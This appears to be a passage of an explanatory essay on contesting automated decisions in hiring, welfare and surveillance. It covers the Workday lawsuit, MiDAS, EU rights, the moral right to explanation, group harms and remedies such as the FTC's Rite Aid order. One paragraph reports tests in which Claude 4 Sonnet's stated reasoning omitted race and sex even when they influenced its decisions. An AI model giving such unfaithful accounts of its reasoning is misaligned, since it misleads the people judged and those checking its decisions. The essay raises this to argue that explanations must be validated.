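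Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says the case covers three features that two companies built using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

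The missing evidence on age is a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case. The comparison between employers weakens the case less than it seems to, because most applications fail at any employer, and a biased feature could still have raised the failure rate. The fact that recruiters make the final decision doesn't settle the matter either, since a recruiter may never open the file of someone the software rates "low".

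Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and who may join them.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

To contest a decision, a person first has to know that a system judged them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says experts think there may be few lawsuits over AI bias in job screening partly because many applicants don't know when employers use AI. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege, according to Mills, that Eightfold broke consumer-reporting law by compiling profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure.

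A notice also has to reach the person. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraudulent claims. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and the software could treat a failure to reply as fraud. People often learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

A person judged by an AI system needs reasons specific enough to dispute. A deaf applicant who is told only that her communication score was 41 has nothing specific to challenge. If the employer tells her that the transcript shows no reply to the third question, she can point to the place in the recording where she replied.

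Someone whom software has rated unreliable should also be able to submit evidence, such as a reference or an explanation for a gap in her work history. A right to correct inaccurate data may not be enough, because every fact in her file could be accurate while the judgement about her character is wrong.

The reviewer must be able to change the result, which requires time to look at the evidence, permission to depart from the score, and a remedy that is still available. If the employer has filled every post by the time it hears the appeal, it could at least guarantee an interview in the next round to an applicant whose appeal succeeds.

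Colorado's law will provide some of this. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, an organisation that makes an adverse decision with such a system's help must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get more information, correct inaccurate data and request human review. Dupree reports that the organisation has 30 days to explain the outcome but must offer review only where this is "commercially reasonable". An employer with 9,900 rejected applicants might argue that reviewing them all would not be commercially reasonable. The state attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation before suing, at least where a fix is possible.

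### Rights in the European Union

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. If an organisation relies on the consent or contract exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

When a vendor's score is used to judge someone, the vendor and its customer might each say that the other made the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions might therefore be weaker in the EU if those customers relied heavily on its ratings.

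In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The same court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company did not have to disclose the whole algorithm. Showing how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

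The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, including when a human made the final choice. This right applies to high-risk systems, so it may have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start in December 2027.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to strengthen the rights of people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A human must decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can demand written reasons and a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the platform's checks reveal a high risk of discriminatory decisions, it must take steps to prevent them in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

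### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for such rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with institutions that have power over people and are hard to avoid, such as employers and welfare agencies. People in these institutions have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", her term for being able to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions. They can plan how to meet the rules if they know them, and they can notice a mistake and hold an official to account if they know how the official applied the rules. Without explanations they can do neither, and Vredenburgh argues that organisations can provide them without too great a burden.

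She thinks people need both a causal explanation of what rule produced the result and a normative explanation of why the rule is justified. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused him because he had changed jobs three times in a year, but it would also have to explain why that should count against him. He could then dispute the facts or argue that the rule is unfair to people on short contracts. He would not need to understand computer code to follow either explanation.

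One objection to explaining decisions is that it helps people game the system, but this is less of a problem for features that applicants have to earn than for those they can fake. An employer that reveals which keywords raise a score will soon receive CVs full of them. But an applicant who learns that a welding certificate matters, and gets one, has become a better candidate. A criterion that stops working as soon as people know about it was probably a poor measure of ability.

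An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even when they affected its decision. An employer that passed on such reasoning in good faith would still mislead applicants. Any explanation should therefore come with evidence that it matches the system's behaviour, such as a test showing that changing the stated feature changes the result.

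Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. One could argue, for instance, that what people really want is a correct decision, and that regular audits would do more to secure it than explanations that few people read. This is persuasive for minor decisions that are easy to check, but less so for social judgements, which an auditor often cannot check independently and about which the person judged may know something that nobody else does.

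### Why individual appeals miss harm to groups

Even a good explanation may not reveal discrimination. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants are equally qualified, and software passes 30% of the younger group and 24% of the older one. It rejects 760 older people, 60 more than if it had passed both groups at 30%. A rejected older applicant cannot tell whether she is one of those 60. A reviewer who reads only her file may see a borderline candidate and reasonably uphold the rejection, and could do the same for all 760.

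Mobley's own experience shows how little one person can infer from being rejected, since a hundred rejections could reflect bias or just long odds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that his lawyers, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 0.04% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. For someone who applied for more competitive jobs and had a 2% chance each time, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be 13%.

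An individual can occasionally expose a pattern. In 2020, iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, immediately rejected an applicant. She reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth, and got an interview. The EEOC then alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Her experiment worked because the alleged rule was absolute; a single pair of applications would usually not reveal a gap of six percentage points in rejection rates.

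Groups need someone who can look at many cases together, such as a regulator, a union or the lawyers in a collective action. But the company often controls the evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June 2026 a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. Privilege encourages companies to seek frank legal advice, but here it also prevents the people alleging a pattern of bias from seeing the tests designed to find one. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring some tests to be done separately from legal advice.

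Employers can also learn from appeals. If three deaf applicants win appeals because of faulty transcripts, the employer should check the transcripts of every deaf applicant it can identify and invite others to come forward.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table lists remedies roughly from mildest to strongest. An employer may need several at once, since retraining a model does not help the people it has already rejected.

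| Remedy | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | A mistake that affected one person, such as a mixed-up file |
| Re-examine everyone affected | A fault that affected many people, such as bad transcripts |
| Retrain or re-instruct the model | A bias that it learned from past records or text |
| Pay compensation | A loss that a new decision cannot undo |
| Suspend the system | Serious harm that will continue until someone finds the cause |
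| Delete the model | Data that the company should not have used, or a score that does not measure what it claims to |

Michigan eventually re-examined 22,427 cases in which MiDAS had found fraud, and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. If the state had waited for people to appeal, it would have missed those who never learned of the accusation or could not face a dispute with the government. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the seizures.

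Compensation is harder to calculate for lost chances. In the example of the 760 older applicants, nobody knows which 60 should have passed. One solution is to pay all 760 for the chance they lost. If one in five people who pass gets a job, the group lost about 12 jobs. If each job was worth $10,000 more than the person's next best option, the total loss is $120,000, or about $158 each. Few people would sue for that amount, so without a collective claim the employer would probably pay nothing.

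Settlements often combine money with other remedies. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants and to invite those allegedly rejected because of their age to reapply. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, settled a case about Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers without admitting fault. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders in certain cases unless an outside party had validated the score.

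The strongest remedies are in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software only matched faces, but an alert led staff to treat the customer as a likely thief. According to the FTC, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. They once searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

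The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled its database with poor-quality images, and had not tracked false matches. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for the same image in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. False matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said it had used the technology in a limited number of shops and had stopped years earlier.

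The FTC's order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same. Deleting only the photographs would have let it keep the benefit of using them. If Rite Aid later adopts another automated biometric system, it must tell customers when it adds them to a database, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. The order provided no money for the people whom staff had wrongly accused. Because the FTC relied on its power over unfair business practices rather than on discrimination law, it did not have to prove racial discrimination.

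A later FTC order was milder and addressed a different fault. In December 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision, a facial-recognition vendor, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company had advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of only about 100,000 people. The settlement bars such claims unless reliable tests support them, but does not require IntelliVision to delete its models. That remedy fits the allegation, which concerned what the company told its customers. The order does not determine whether the software treats people fairly.

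### When a correction causes new harm

A correction can also create a new disadvantage, as Amsterdam discovered when the bias in its reweighted welfare model reversed.

Even a fair appeals process can create or widen a gap between groups if people in one group appeal more often. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 100 people from each of two groups, and every appeal succeeds. If 20 people appeal from the first group and five from the second, 80 people remain wrongly rejected in the first and 95 in the second. The appeals helped 25 people and harmed nobody, but they made the groups unequal. Automatic re-examination would avoid this because nobody would have to appeal.

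When places are limited, re-examining decisions can take something from people who did nothing wrong. If an employer withdraws 20 interview invitations to make room for 20 people it wrongly rejected, it breaks a promise to the people it invited. Adding interviews, or giving the wrongly rejected people priority in the next round, would put the burden on the employer instead.

Suspending a system usually returns its work to people, who may be more biased than the software. If an employer's recruiters are more biased than its hiring software, suspending the software will do harm unless the employer also improves the recruiters' methods. A shop should still stop sending false theft alerts immediately, even if it doesn't yet know how well its guards would do without them.

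Deleting a model too early can destroy evidence that its victims need. Before ordering deletion, a regulator could require the company to deposit a sealed copy of the model, along with records of its decisions, and to identify everyone affected.

An employer should therefore test a corrected system as if it were new. The test should use new applicants and cover every group for which there is enough data, not only the one that complained. It should compare the corrected system with both the old version and human recruiters, because the corrected system can be better than the old one and still worse than the recruiters. The employer can then use the system for a random share of applicants and decide in advance what result would make the employer stop using it.
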